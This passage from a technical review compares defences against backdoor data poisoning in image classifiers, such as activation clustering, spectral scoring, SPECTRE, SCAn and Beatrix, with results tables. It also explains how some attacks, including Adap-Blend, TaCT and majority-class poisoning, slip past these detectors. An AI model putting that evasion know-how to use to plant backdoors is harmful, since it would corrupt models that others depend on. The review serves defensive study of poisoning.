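Activation clustering probably fails against WaNet on GTSRB for the opposite reason: the target class contains too much poison for the size test. The dataset has 43 classes averaging about 900 images each, and a 5% poison rate adds nearly 2,000 poisoned images to one of them. The target class would need more than 3,600 clean images to keep the poison below 35% of the class. SCAn, another detector based on activations, found 93.1% of the same poisoned images.

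Results from a single dataset can be misleading. When the attack was limited to one source class, activation clustering detected none of the poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 but 99.5% on GTSRB. GTSRB had a slightly higher poison rate and more classes. With more classes, poisoned examples usually make up a larger share of the target class at the same poison rate.

### All-to-all and untargeted relabelling

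Hou and colleagues' results seem to show that activation clustering fails whenever the poison has more than one target label. They used ResNet-18 and poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | One target: poison found | All-to-all: poison found | Untargeted: poison found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| Blend | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trojan | 99.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| IAD | 99.5% | 0% | 0.04% |
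| WaNet | 90.4% | 0% | 0.3% |
| ISSBA | 99.9% | 0% | 0.2% |
| SIBA (changes few pixels) | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Label-consistent | 0% | – | – |

These scores conflict with the 2018 digit experiments, in which Chen and colleagues separated all-to-all poison almost perfectly when it made up the same share of each class. Photographs are harder than digits, but the false positives suggest another explanation. In all seven all-to-all tests, the software wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean images, or roughly 4,500. Retraining without the flagged images lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points.

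With a tenth of CIFAR-10 poisoned, each class has about 4,500 clean images, and a network that can no longer recognise one of ten classes loses about ten points of accuracy. The software therefore seems to have discarded all the clean images of one class and kept the poisoned ones. If so, k-means had separated the two groups, but the software flagged the wrong one.

The results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fit the same explanation. Each class holds 0.5% of the clean images, and the software flagged 0.46% to 0.50% of clean images in the three all-to-all tests. The single-target results on CIFAR-10 also suggest an unusual rule for choosing the cluster. Poison made up about half of the target class, so a 35% cut-off should have missed it, yet the software flagged it. A rule that picked the larger cluster of one class could explain both sets of results, although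 Hou and colleagues describe the method as flagging the smaller one.

The zero for the label-consistent attack is simpler to explain, because a clean-label attack with a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10 poisons the whole target class and leaves no clean examples to separate. Before any defence, the network's ordinary accuracy was 84.2%, about nine points below most of the others, as expected if it had never seen a clean image of that class.

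Hou and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the use of only one layer. Their detector, which combines all the hidden layers, found at least 95.8% of the poison in every all-to-all test and at least 80.5% in every untargeted one. The network's activations therefore contained enough information to find the poison. But their detector also groups the data differently, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra layers.

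### Poison that mixes with clean examples

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade the method in 2018, but researchers have since made poisoned examples whose activations mix with those of clean ones. Qi and colleagues tested two such attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, and activation clustering detected none of the poisoned examples in any run on either dataset. Adap-Patch still succeeded 99.8% of the time after retraining on CIFAR-10.

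On CIFAR-10, the low poison rate of 0.3% might alone explain the failure. GTSRB is a better comparison because the method detected other attacks there at the same poison rates. At 0.3%, it found 86.6% of the Dynamic poison but none of Adap-Patch. At 0.5%, it found 99.5% of the poison from the attack limited to one source class but none of Adap-Blend. The mixing itself is therefore the more likely cause.

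SPECTRE still found 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poison and 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10, but none of either on GTSRB. When Qi and colleagues plotted the activations for Adap-Blend, poison and clean images separated much more clearly in a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights than in a smaller network with 270,000. A defender who examines the data with a small network to save computation may therefore miss poison that a larger one would reveal.

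### Natural features that work like triggers

Natural subgroups can cause the opposite error, in which the method flags clean examples as poisoned. In Qi and colleagues' tests, activation clustering flagged an average of 3.5% of the images in clean CIFAR-10 and 7.1% in clean GTSRB. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can avoid this kind of confusion without assumptions about the data or the attack.

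One argument compares backdoor detection with robust statistics, which can find corrupted points when the distribution of clean points is roughly known. Nobody has such a description for photographs, so a defender cannot say in general which images are abnormal. On this view, a trigger is just another feature of the data, like an animal's ears or a grassy background.

They support this with two kinds of example. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other images containing a hat as cats. The other kind does not require changing the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a network classify it as a tennis ball, and earlier research found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes a network more likely to classify them as deer.

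Activation clustering can show that a class contains a distinct subgroup, but not that someone planted it. Suppose two defenders receive identical training sets that include images of cats in hats. An attacker added these images to one set, while those in the other are ordinary photos of cats whose owners dressed them up. If both defenders train in the same way, they get the same activations and the same clusters, so the method must flag the images in both cases or in neither.

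The original method's retraining test helps detect corrupted labels, because they conflict with correctly labelled examples elsewhere in the data. The pictures of cats in hats are correctly labelled, so they pass this test whether or not an attacker added them. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument therefore poses the greatest problem for detecting clean-label poison. A clean reference set could help there too, for example by showing that hats are much rarer in trusted pictures of cats.

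Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define strength by how much one more example with a feature changes the network's output on other examples with it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k such examples. The output is the margin, which is the score for the labelled class minus the highest score for any other class. The assumption requires the trigger to be stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training images. The justification given is that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one instead.

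Defences that assume the trigger is an unusually strong feature can fail too. A feature's strength here is how much the network's output changes when more examples containing it are added to the training data. In one test, 100,000 networks were trained on random halves of the data for each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Estimated strength distinguished poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven versions, but only 0.609 in the eighth, where 5% of the data was poisoned. A random half of that dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more hardly changed the network's output, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% instead raised the AUROC to 0.993.

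Activation clustering did little to repair the models in the same eight tests, which used a nine-layer network. For the four corrupted-label attacks, accuracy on triggered images changed by less than one percentage point after retraining. For the clean-label attacks, it rose by 1.6 to 9.2 points, and in the best of these cases it reached 82.8%, compared with 83.7% for Khaddaj and colleagues' own method. These accuracies do not show whether k-means failed to isolate the poison or the software flagged the wrong clusters.

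A defender who follows the strongest-feature idea might treat natural triggers as threats too. Anyone can add antlers to a picture, so an attacker could exploit the weakness even if nobody planted it. But deleting every picture of a deer with antlers would make the network worse at recognising deer.

### A hidden class with no trigger

The line between a subgroup and an attack is even less clear when the attacker doesn't add a trigger. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, study an attacker who adds examples of a class missing from the official list and labels them as a known class. An access-control system might, for instance, learn to accept an unlisted kind of intruder as an authorised visitor. The unlisted object itself causes the error, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense. But ordinary testing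 misses it, as it would a backdoor, because the test set contains no inputs that cause the error.

Each CIFAR-10 class was hidden under each of the other nine labels in turn, producing 90 attacked ResNet-18 networks. On average, the networks assigned 93.4% of new images from the hidden class to the chosen label. Their accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, against 93.5% for clean networks. On ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, with a 34-layer network, the share of hidden-class images assigned to the chosen label was 77.2%.

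The success rates probably overstate the attack's effect for similar classes. A clean network trained without any trucks must still give a truck one of the known labels, which would often be "automobile".

Yang and colleagues did not test activation clustering, but the earlier experiments suggest why it might work poorly. A hidden class has no examples under its own label, like the digits in Chen and colleagues' merged class, so training does not reward the network for telling it apart from the real class.

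The network may still represent the hidden class differently. Yang and colleagues searched attacked networks for inputs that the network classified confidently but whose activations had little in common with those of any known class. The resulting images often showed traits of the hidden class, such as the cross shape of an aeroplane or the triangular sails of a ship. The search distinguished attacked networks from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on Tiny-ImageNet. K-means might therefore find two groups under the label.

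Even if clustering separated the hidden class from the real one, the defender would still have to interpret the clusters. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each class supplied 5,000 images, so the defender could not use cluster size to tell which was hidden. The result of the retraining test would depend on which classes the attacker combined. If trucks were hidden among automobiles, a network trained without the trucks might still classify them as automobiles, and the cluster would pass as clean. If frogs were hidden among ships, removing either group could leave the network unable to recognise it, and both clusters would look poisoned.

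Yang and colleagues make the same point about clustering in general. Finding a cluster does not prove that the subgroup is a real class or that someone mislabelled it. Someone looking at the images would immediately notice frogs among ships. With less familiar data, such as network traffic, the defender would need to know what the label was supposed to include.

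## How does spectral scoring differ from clustering?

Activation clustering splits the activations of each class into two groups. Spectral Signatures, which Tran and colleagues published in 2018, relies on the same gap in the activations, but scores each example and removes the highest-scoring ones. Because the scores only rank the examples, the method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to remove, and it does not show whether a class is poisoned.

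### Scoring examples along one direction

As in activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data and then treats each class separately:

1. Subtract the class's average activations from those of every example.
2. Find v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred activations vary most. This is the first direction that PCA would keep.
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along v.
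4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed limit on poisoned examples.

The defender then trains a new network from scratch on what is left. With h for an example's activations and m for the class average, the score is:

score = ((h − m) · v)²

In the ten-value example from the k-means run, there is only one direction and the average is 1.2. The two poisoned 6s score about 23, the two −1s score 4.8, and the other clean values score less. If the defender assumes at most two poisoned examples, the method removes three examples: both 6s and one of the −1s.

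Spectral scoring removes the same number of images from every class, poisoned or not. With the limit on poisoned images set at 500 on CIFAR-10, it discards 750 images from each of ten classes, or 7,500 in total, and at least 7,000 of them are clean if the limit is correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe both spectral scoring and activation clustering as prone to discarding large amounts of clean data. Setting the limit too low leaves poisoned images in the dataset. If the poisoned class contains 1,000 of them, removing 750 images leaves at least 250.

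### When the ranking should work

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if their averages are far enough apart. Let a be the class share, D the distance between the averages, and σ² a variance that neither group exceeds in any direction. Their condition is:

D² ≥ 6σ² / a

When the gap is large enough, some cut-off on the score leaves less than a fraction *a* of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction *a* of the poisoned ones below it. The required gap grows as the share of poison shrinks: about 7.7σ at 10%, 11σ at 5% and 24σ at 1%.

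The poisoned share, a, matters because v is the direction in which the activations vary most. As in the k-means calculation, a gap of D between the poisoned and clean means adds a(1 − a)D² to the variance. If this is large compared with the natural variation, v must point mostly along the gap. If it is small, v follows some natural difference, such as the animal's pose, and the scores do little to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

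The approximate condition for k-means has the same form, with 0.64 in place of 6. This does not mean k-means is nine times as sensitive, because the 0.64 depends on the data being bell-shaped, while the theorem covers groups of any shape. Tran and colleagues also did not try to find the smallest constant that works.

Their measurements show that the theorem's constant of 6 is cautious. Adding 500 poisoned planes to the 5,000 birds moved the class average by 6.2 units, which implies a gap of about 68 units between the clean and poisoned averages, or 4.0 times the largest standard deviation of the clean birds. For poisoned cars among the cats, the gap was about 5.6 times the largest standard deviation of the clean cats. The theorem requires a ratio of 8.1 at this share of poisoned images, yet spectral scoring removed all but 7 of the 500 poisoned planes and all of the poisoned cars.

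### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000, which makes the class share 4.8% or 9.1%. The trigger was a coloured pixel or a small shape. These are four of the sixteen runs in their main results:

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
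|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Horses | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen runs. After retraining, attack success was always within one percentage point of the rate for a clean network, even with 57 poisoned bird images left in the data. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 92.2% and 93.0%, against 92.7% for the clean network, so discarding clean images barely affected accuracy here.

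### Why the scores fail as poison approaches half the class

Spectral scoring measures distance from the class average, and poison moves that average. Along the line between the two groups, the average lies a fraction a of the way from the clean examples to the poisoned ones. Clean examples are therefore a distance aD from it and poisoned ones (1 − a)D. Squaring both gives:

poisoned score / clean score = ((1 − a) / a)²

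| Class share | Poison's distance from the average | Clean distance from the average | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99D | 0.01D | 9,801 |
| 10% | 0.90D | 0.10D | 81 |
| 33% | 0.67D | 0.33D | 4 |
| 50% | 0.50D | 0.50D | 1 |
| 60% | 0.40D | 0.60D | 0.44 |

(The table ignores variation within each group, which blurs the difference further.)

When half of the examples in a class are poisoned, the poisoned and clean groups are equally far from the average, on opposite sides. Spectral scoring squares these distances, so the scores don't show which side an example is on. Above 50%, clean examples score higher, so spectral scoring removes them first. Always flagging the smaller cluster also fails once poisoned examples reach 50%, although k-means can still separate the groups.

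This probably accounts for a result that Tamang left unexplained. In the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier, the AUROC of spectral scoring fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545 as the poison rate rose from 1% to 10%. The score ratios at those rates are 100, 4 and 1.

Part of the fall, though, comes from the way Tamang computed AUROC. The software replaced each score with the example's percentile rank within its class and then pooled all ten classes. The highest-scoring image in a clean class therefore ranks as high as the highest-scoring poisoned one. In a class that is half poison, even a perfect ranking spreads the poisoned images over ranks from 0.5 to 1, where they compete with half of every clean class. The best possible AUROC can be worked out from the class sizes, and so can the AUROC within the target class that would produce each reported figure:

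| Poison rate | Class share | Score ratio | Reported AUROC | Best possible | Implied AUROC within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 100 | 0.934 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 33% | 4 | 0.811 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.545 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The drop to 0.811 is thus mostly an effect of the pooling, but the drop to 0.545 is real and occurs where the ratio reaches 1. This explanation is inferred from averages, and v might instead have pointed along some natural difference between the images. Plotting the projections on v before squaring them would help settle the question. If the poisoned and clean images formed separate groups on opposite sides of zero, that would confirm the explanation and suggest that k-means had separated them in the same runs.

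### SPECTRE and smaller amounts of poison

When only a small share of the examples is poisoned, spectral scoring is weakest in its choice of the direction v. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that a single direction was not always enough for models trained on program code, and scored each example on the ten directions of greatest variation. But the gap between poisoned and clean examples can also lie in a direction where the clean examples hardly vary, ranked well below the top ten.

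Suppose the clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. Poison makes up 2% of the class and lies 5 units away in the second direction. The variances are then:

first direction: 100

second direction: 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 25 = 1.49

Spectral scoring misses the poison because it uses only the direction of greatest variance, and the poisoned examples are separated from the clean ones along a different direction. The gap there is five standard deviations, but it adds at most 6.25 to the variance, which happens when half the examples are poisoned. That is too little to make this the direction of greatest variance, so adding more poison would not help spectral scoring find it.

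SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects this by rescaling the data until the clean examples vary equally in all directions. In the example, the variances become 1 and 1.49, so the second direction has the larger variance. Poisoned examples have an average squared score of about 26 along that direction, compared with 1 for clean ones.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and rescaling by the variation of the whole class would defeat the purpose. Every direction would then have a variance of exactly 1, including the one with the gap. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean μ and covariance Σ (the variances in all directions and how they are related) with a robust method. This method repeatedly looks for a pattern in which the data vary more than a bell curve would allow, drops the most extreme examples and estimates again. The rescaled activations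 are:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

A covariance estimate needs many more examples than dimensions, but the network produced 4,096 activations per image and each class had only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the data to fewer directions, choosing the number that gives the strongest final scores. The final score counts all the remaining directions but gives more weight to those in which the rescaled data still vary unusually, so it can catch poison spread over several directions as well as poison concentrated in one.

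Hayase and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, mostly with pictures of trucks labelled as deer. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned image carried one of three coloured pixels and the test images carried all three, which spreads the signal over several directions.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Removed by spectral scoring | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
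|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.4% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 40 | 249 |
| Clean-label, blended images | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |

The tests of the first five attacks also included retraining the network after each defence. Attack success was at most 0.1% after SPECTRE. It was at least 82% after spectral scoring or activation clustering, except when spectral scoring was used against 500 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger. With 125 such images, spectral scoring removed only clean images of deer, and attack success rose to 83.4%. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of that rise may be chance.

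The clustering column is harder to interpret because Hayase and colleagues removed a random sample from the cluster they had told the software held more poison, whereas Chen and colleagues would delete the whole cluster. In the one-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, 54 of the 375 removed images (14%) were poisoned, while poisoned images made up 5% of the class. Sampling from a cluster of about 1,740 images that contained all 250 poisoned ones would give the same result, and deleting that cluster would remove the backdoor along with a third of the class. The low counts therefore show that the clusters were heavily mixed, but they don't show that activation clustering would have left the poison in place.

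On nine other pairs of classes, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of the 500 images poisoned in the one-pixel attack. But it can also fail. In the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, it found none for two pairs and one for a third. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the representations of poisoned and clean images in an earlier layer, in which case rescaling cannot separate them again.

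The method also requires a rough estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It can identify the target class without being given it, and did so correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%. However, it picks the class with the strongest scores, so it would also pick one in clean data. Later comparisons often supply the missing information. For example, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave SPECTRE both the target class and the number of poisoned images. SPECTRE's results in such tests are therefore better than a defender without that information should expect.

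SPECTRE measures distance from the estimated clean average, so a large poisoned group should not shift its reference point halfway towards the poisoned group, as it does in spectral scoring. It is unclear whether this holds in practice when the poisoned share is high, because the robust estimate relies on a clean majority and Hayase and colleagues tested no more than 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,500.

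### Does combining the two signals help?

Tamang combined the original spectral method with activation clustering by averaging each example's spectral percentile rank with its clustering flag (1 if flagged, 0 if not). On the chest X-rays, the combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every poison rate, compared with 0.894 to 0.986 for spectral scoring alone.

Tamang did not compare the fused score with clustering on the same measure, but a yes-or-no flag has an AUROC too:

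AUROC of a flag = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

If clustering flagged almost no clean images in the poisoned datasets, the comparison is:

| Dataset | Poison rate | Spectral scoring | Clustering flag (calculated) | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
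| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.545 |

Fusion adds almost nothing to clustering on the X-rays. On CIFAR-10, it gains 0.01 at a poison rate of 1% and loses nearly 0.02 at 5%. Its large advantage over spectral scoring again comes mostly from pooling. On the X-rays, the best AUROC that percentile ranks could reach was about 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90, so spectral scoring already ranked the target class almost perfectly. It didn't indicate which class to look at, and the clustering flag supplied that information.

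The loss at 5% on CIFAR-10 shows why neither signal makes up for the other's misses. Clustering missed about 4% of the poisoned images, and the fused result implies that these also had lower spectral ranks than most clean images. A poisoned image that k-means places with the clean ones probably lies between the two groups. When a third of the images in the class are poisoned, the class average also lies between the groups, so the image's squared score is small.

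Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top tenth of its class. In the one X-ray run reported in detail, clustering flagged all 235 poisoned images and no clean ones, while the stricter rule flagged only 145 of the poisoned images. Even a perfect spectral ranking could not have raised that number, because 145 is a tenth of the 1,449 images in the target class. With half the class poisoned, the rule could find at most a fifth of the poisoned images.

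Requiring both methods to flag an image did not prevent false alarms. In both runs where clustering flagged clean CIFAR-10 images, some of those images also had spectral scores in the top tenth. An unusual subgroup of clean images can be far from the class average and form its own cluster, so both methods can flag it.

Combining clustering with SPECTRE might be more useful, since SPECTRE can find small groups that k-means misses and k-means can separate groups of equal size. Tamang left the comparison with SPECTRE to future work.

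## What do later activation-based detectors change?

SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. Several other detectors avoid this by changing one part of activation clustering. Cluster Impurity and CCA-UD choose the number of clusters in each class from the data, and they replace the test of cluster size. SCAn, Beatrix and SCR use a clean reference set to learn how ordinary examples vary. FLARE uses activations from all the hidden layers instead of one.

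### Choosing the number of clusters

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis introduced Cluster Impurity in 2019, in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*. It models each class as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds in the full activation space, Xiang and colleagues explain, without first compressing the activations. The Bayesian information criterion sets the number of clouds:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

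Here m is the number of values the mixture has to fit, n is the number of examples and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture. The defender keeps the mixture with the lowest BIC, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its added complexity. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), the mixture with the lowest BIC had one cluster for clean MNIST classes and two for poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, clean classes sometimes needed more than one cluster, so the defender could not tell from the number of clusters whether a class was poisoned.

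Cluster Impurity therefore tests each cluster by blurring its images slightly and running them through the same network again:

impurity = images whose predicted class changes / images in the cluster

If the blur destroys the trigger, a doctored stop sign is classified as a stop sign again, while most real speed-limit signs keep their label. A cluster counts as poisoned if its impurity exceeds 0.1. In one experiment the criterion produced 18 clusters, and the only one with high impurity came from the attacked class.

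Cluster Impurity ignores cluster size, so it still works when poison makes up most of a class. When poisoned digits with corrupted labels made up 55% of a class, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.953 for Cluster Impurity and 0.001 for activation clustering. But the test works only if blurring removes the trigger and the poisoned images carry a wrong label. When the trigger was a gradual change in brightness, which survives blurring, the average AUROC was 0.178. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means blurring changed the predictions for clean images more often than for poisoned ones. Clean-label poison also defeats the test, because an image of a bird labelled "bird" should still be classified as a bird after blurring removes the trigger.

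### Adding a cluster's deviation to other images

CCA-UD, which Guo and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the blur with a test that also works on clean-label poison. For each class, the defender:

1. compresses the activations to two dimensions with UMAP;
2. groups them by density with DBSCAN, which leaves isolated points as outliers;
3. returns to the full activations and subtracts the average of the class's clean reference examples from the average of each cluster;
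4. adds this difference, β, to the activations of clean examples from all the other classes, and counts how many of them the network now assigns to the class under inspection.

The count, as a share, is the misclassification ratio:

MR = share of other classes' clean examples for which f₂(max(0, h + β)) is the inspected class

Here h is an example's activations and f₂ is the part of the network after the layer being read. The layer cannot output negative values, so the maximum replaces them with zero.

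In the earlier three-coordinate network, clean target examples have activations (4, 0, 0) and clean-label poison has (4, 0, 8), so their difference β is (0, 0, 8). Adding β to the activations of a clean source example, (0, 4, 0), gives (0, 4, 8), which the network assigns to the target class. This happens because β contains only the trigger's effect, and the trigger works on any image.

When corrupted-label poison comes from a single source class, β changes the classification of only some examples. Here β is (−4, 4, 8), which contains source features as well as the trigger. Adding it to a source example gives (0, 8, 8), so the source and target classes tie at 8. Adding it to an example of a third class, which has a 4 in a unit of its own, does change the classification, because the target class scores 8 and the others score 4 each. Such partial results are enough in practice because Guo and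 colleagues derived very low cut-offs from clean data. They counted a cluster as poisoned if β changed the classification of at least 2% of the other classes' examples on CIFAR-10, or 5% on photographs of faces.

A clean class can split into several clusters without causing a false alarm, as long as the difference between them, such as bright or dim lighting on a face, does not make the network classify other people as that person. Guo and colleagues found that this held for the faces, whose clean classes did split. With three triggers aimed at three different people, the test found 99.7% of the poisoned images, with 0.6% false positives. It would presumably still flag a natural feature that behaves like a trigger, such as the cats' hats in Khaddaj and colleagues' example, because adding a hat makes the network classify other images as cats.

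CCA-UD flags DBSCAN's outliers without testing them. This could help catch poisoned groups too small to form a cluster, but it also discards any clean image that DBSCAN marks as an outlier.

### Measuring distances in units of normal variation

Activation clustering inspects each class separately, with no information about how much its clean examples should vary. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows why this matters with TaCT, a source-specific attack whose trigger works only on images from one class.

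In an ordinary attack, the trigger outweighs the image's other features. Tang and colleagues poisoned 200 German traffic signs, all from one class, and the network assigned the target label to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes. When they pasted the trigger onto random images belonging to no class, the rate was 98.7%. TaCT prevents this by adding cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network must combine the trigger with the features of the source class. With 2% of the data poisoned and 0.1% used as cover, 97% of triggered source images received the target label, compared with 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, poisoned and clean images overlapped.

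Their detector, SCAn, assumes that an example's activations are the sum of an identity, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose:

h = μ_c + ε

It also assumes that ε follows the same distribution in every class, so the defender can estimate its covariance matrix, S, from clean examples of all the classes together. SCAn then fits each class twice, once with a single identity μ and once with two, μ₁ and μ₂, and measures how much the second fit improves on the first:

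J = Σ [(h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ) − (h − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_j)]

Here μ_j is the identity of the example's group. If the identities are plain averages, J equals n · a(1 − a) · D². This is the same expression as the gain from a k-means split, except that the distance D is now in units of normal variation.

Rescaling helps here for the same reason as in SPECTRE. In the earlier example, the clean standard deviations are 10 and 1, and the poison is 5 units away in the narrow direction. If 50 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, separating the poison in the raw activations reduces the sum of squares by about 1,190, while halving the clean examples along the wide direction reduces it by about 60,500, so k-means misses the poison. After rescaling by S, separating the poison still reduces the sum by about 1,190, but halving the clean examples reduces it by only about 605.

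Even a clean class has a positive J, because two groups always fit better than one. SCAn therefore compares each class with the median class and flags it if its score is more than e², or about 7.4, typical deviations away. This works only while most classes are clean. Tang and colleagues found that, with clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss infected classes once there were eight or more triggers with different targets. An attacker can evade SCAn by poisoning more than half of the classes, but on ImageNet this lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the trigger's success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

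When the cut-off was set to catch 95% of the classes targeted by TaCT, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes on German traffic signs, while activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, SCAn flagged no clean classes and activation clustering flagged 21.1%. Neither method raised a false alarm against ordinary attacks at the same 95% setting.

### When the averages coincide

SCAn assumes that the two groups have different averages. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, argue that this assumption fails when every image has its own trigger, because the poisoned examples are no longer all shifted in the same way. Their detector, Beatrix, examines how the activations in a layer vary together.

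A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a small map showing where in the image some pattern occurs. With v as a table that has one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is:

G = v vᵀ

Each entry is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In a clean image the channels are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and in a poisoned one they are (2, 0) and (2, 0). Each channel adds up to 2 in both images, so a method that averages over positions cannot distinguish them. The entry for the pair of channels is 0 in the clean image and 4 in the poisoned one, where both channels are active at the same position.

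Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, which raise the activations to a power p before multiplying and take the p-th root afterwards, so that strong activations count for more. For each entry, the defender takes the median over the clean reference examples of a class and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. An entry is normal if it lies within ten MADs of the median. Outside that range it adds to the example's score in proportion to the excess:

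deviation = (value − upper limit) / upper limit

The formula for values that are too low is the mirror image. The score averages over all entries, and the defender sets the cut-off from clean examples, for instance so that 95% of them pass. A further test identifies which classes are poisoned by comparing the flagged and unflagged examples of each class, using a statistic sensitive to the whole shape of a distribution and not only its average.

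Ma and colleagues used 30 clean images per class. Eight were enough to identify the target class, and the method tolerated poison in up to 16% of the supposedly clean images. They measured how well three detectors picked out the target classes of backdoored networks:

| Detector | Traffic signs: one fixed trigger | Traffic signs: trigger varies by image | CIFAR-10: one fixed trigger | CIFAR-10: trigger varies by image |
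|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

(The figures are F1 scores for classes, not for individual examples.)

The 11.1% for activation clustering mostly reflects false alarms. The method flagged 32 of the 43 target classes, but its 6% precision implies that it also flagged about 500 of the 1,806 clean ones. Ma and colleagues and Tang and colleagues judged classes by the silhouette score, the weakest usable measure in the original experiments. With other rules for choosing the cluster, activation clustering found 99.5% of the poison in two tests described earlier, of TaCT on traffic signs and a variable trigger on CIFAR-10. Clustering may therefore have separated the poisoned from the clean data in many of these cases, even though the silhouette score could not identify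 the poisoned classes.

### Five detectors on the same attacks

In the experiments that varied the class share, Guo and colleagues also ran Cluster Impurity, SCAn and Beatrix. These are the AUROC values, averaged over all the class shares tested:

| Attack | Activation clustering | Cluster Impurity | SCAn | Beatrix | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: patch, corrupted labels | 0.728 | 0.964 | 0.848 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
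| Digits: brightness ramp, corrupted labels | 0.733 | 0.178 | 0.868 | 0.908 | 0.996 |
| Digits: patch, clean labels | 0.785 | 0.488 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| Traffic signs: wave, corrupted labels | 0.897 | 0.958 | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Clothing: brightness ramp, clean labels | 0.900 | 0.106 | – | 0.519 | 0.997 |

On the corrupted-label digits, SCAn's AUROC fell to almost zero when 55% of the class carried the patch, which lowered its averages. Guo and colleagues had SCAn flag the smaller of its two groups, so it failed there for the same reason as activation clustering. At lower shares it was much more sensitive than activation clustering. When 5% of the class carried the patch, its AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.628.

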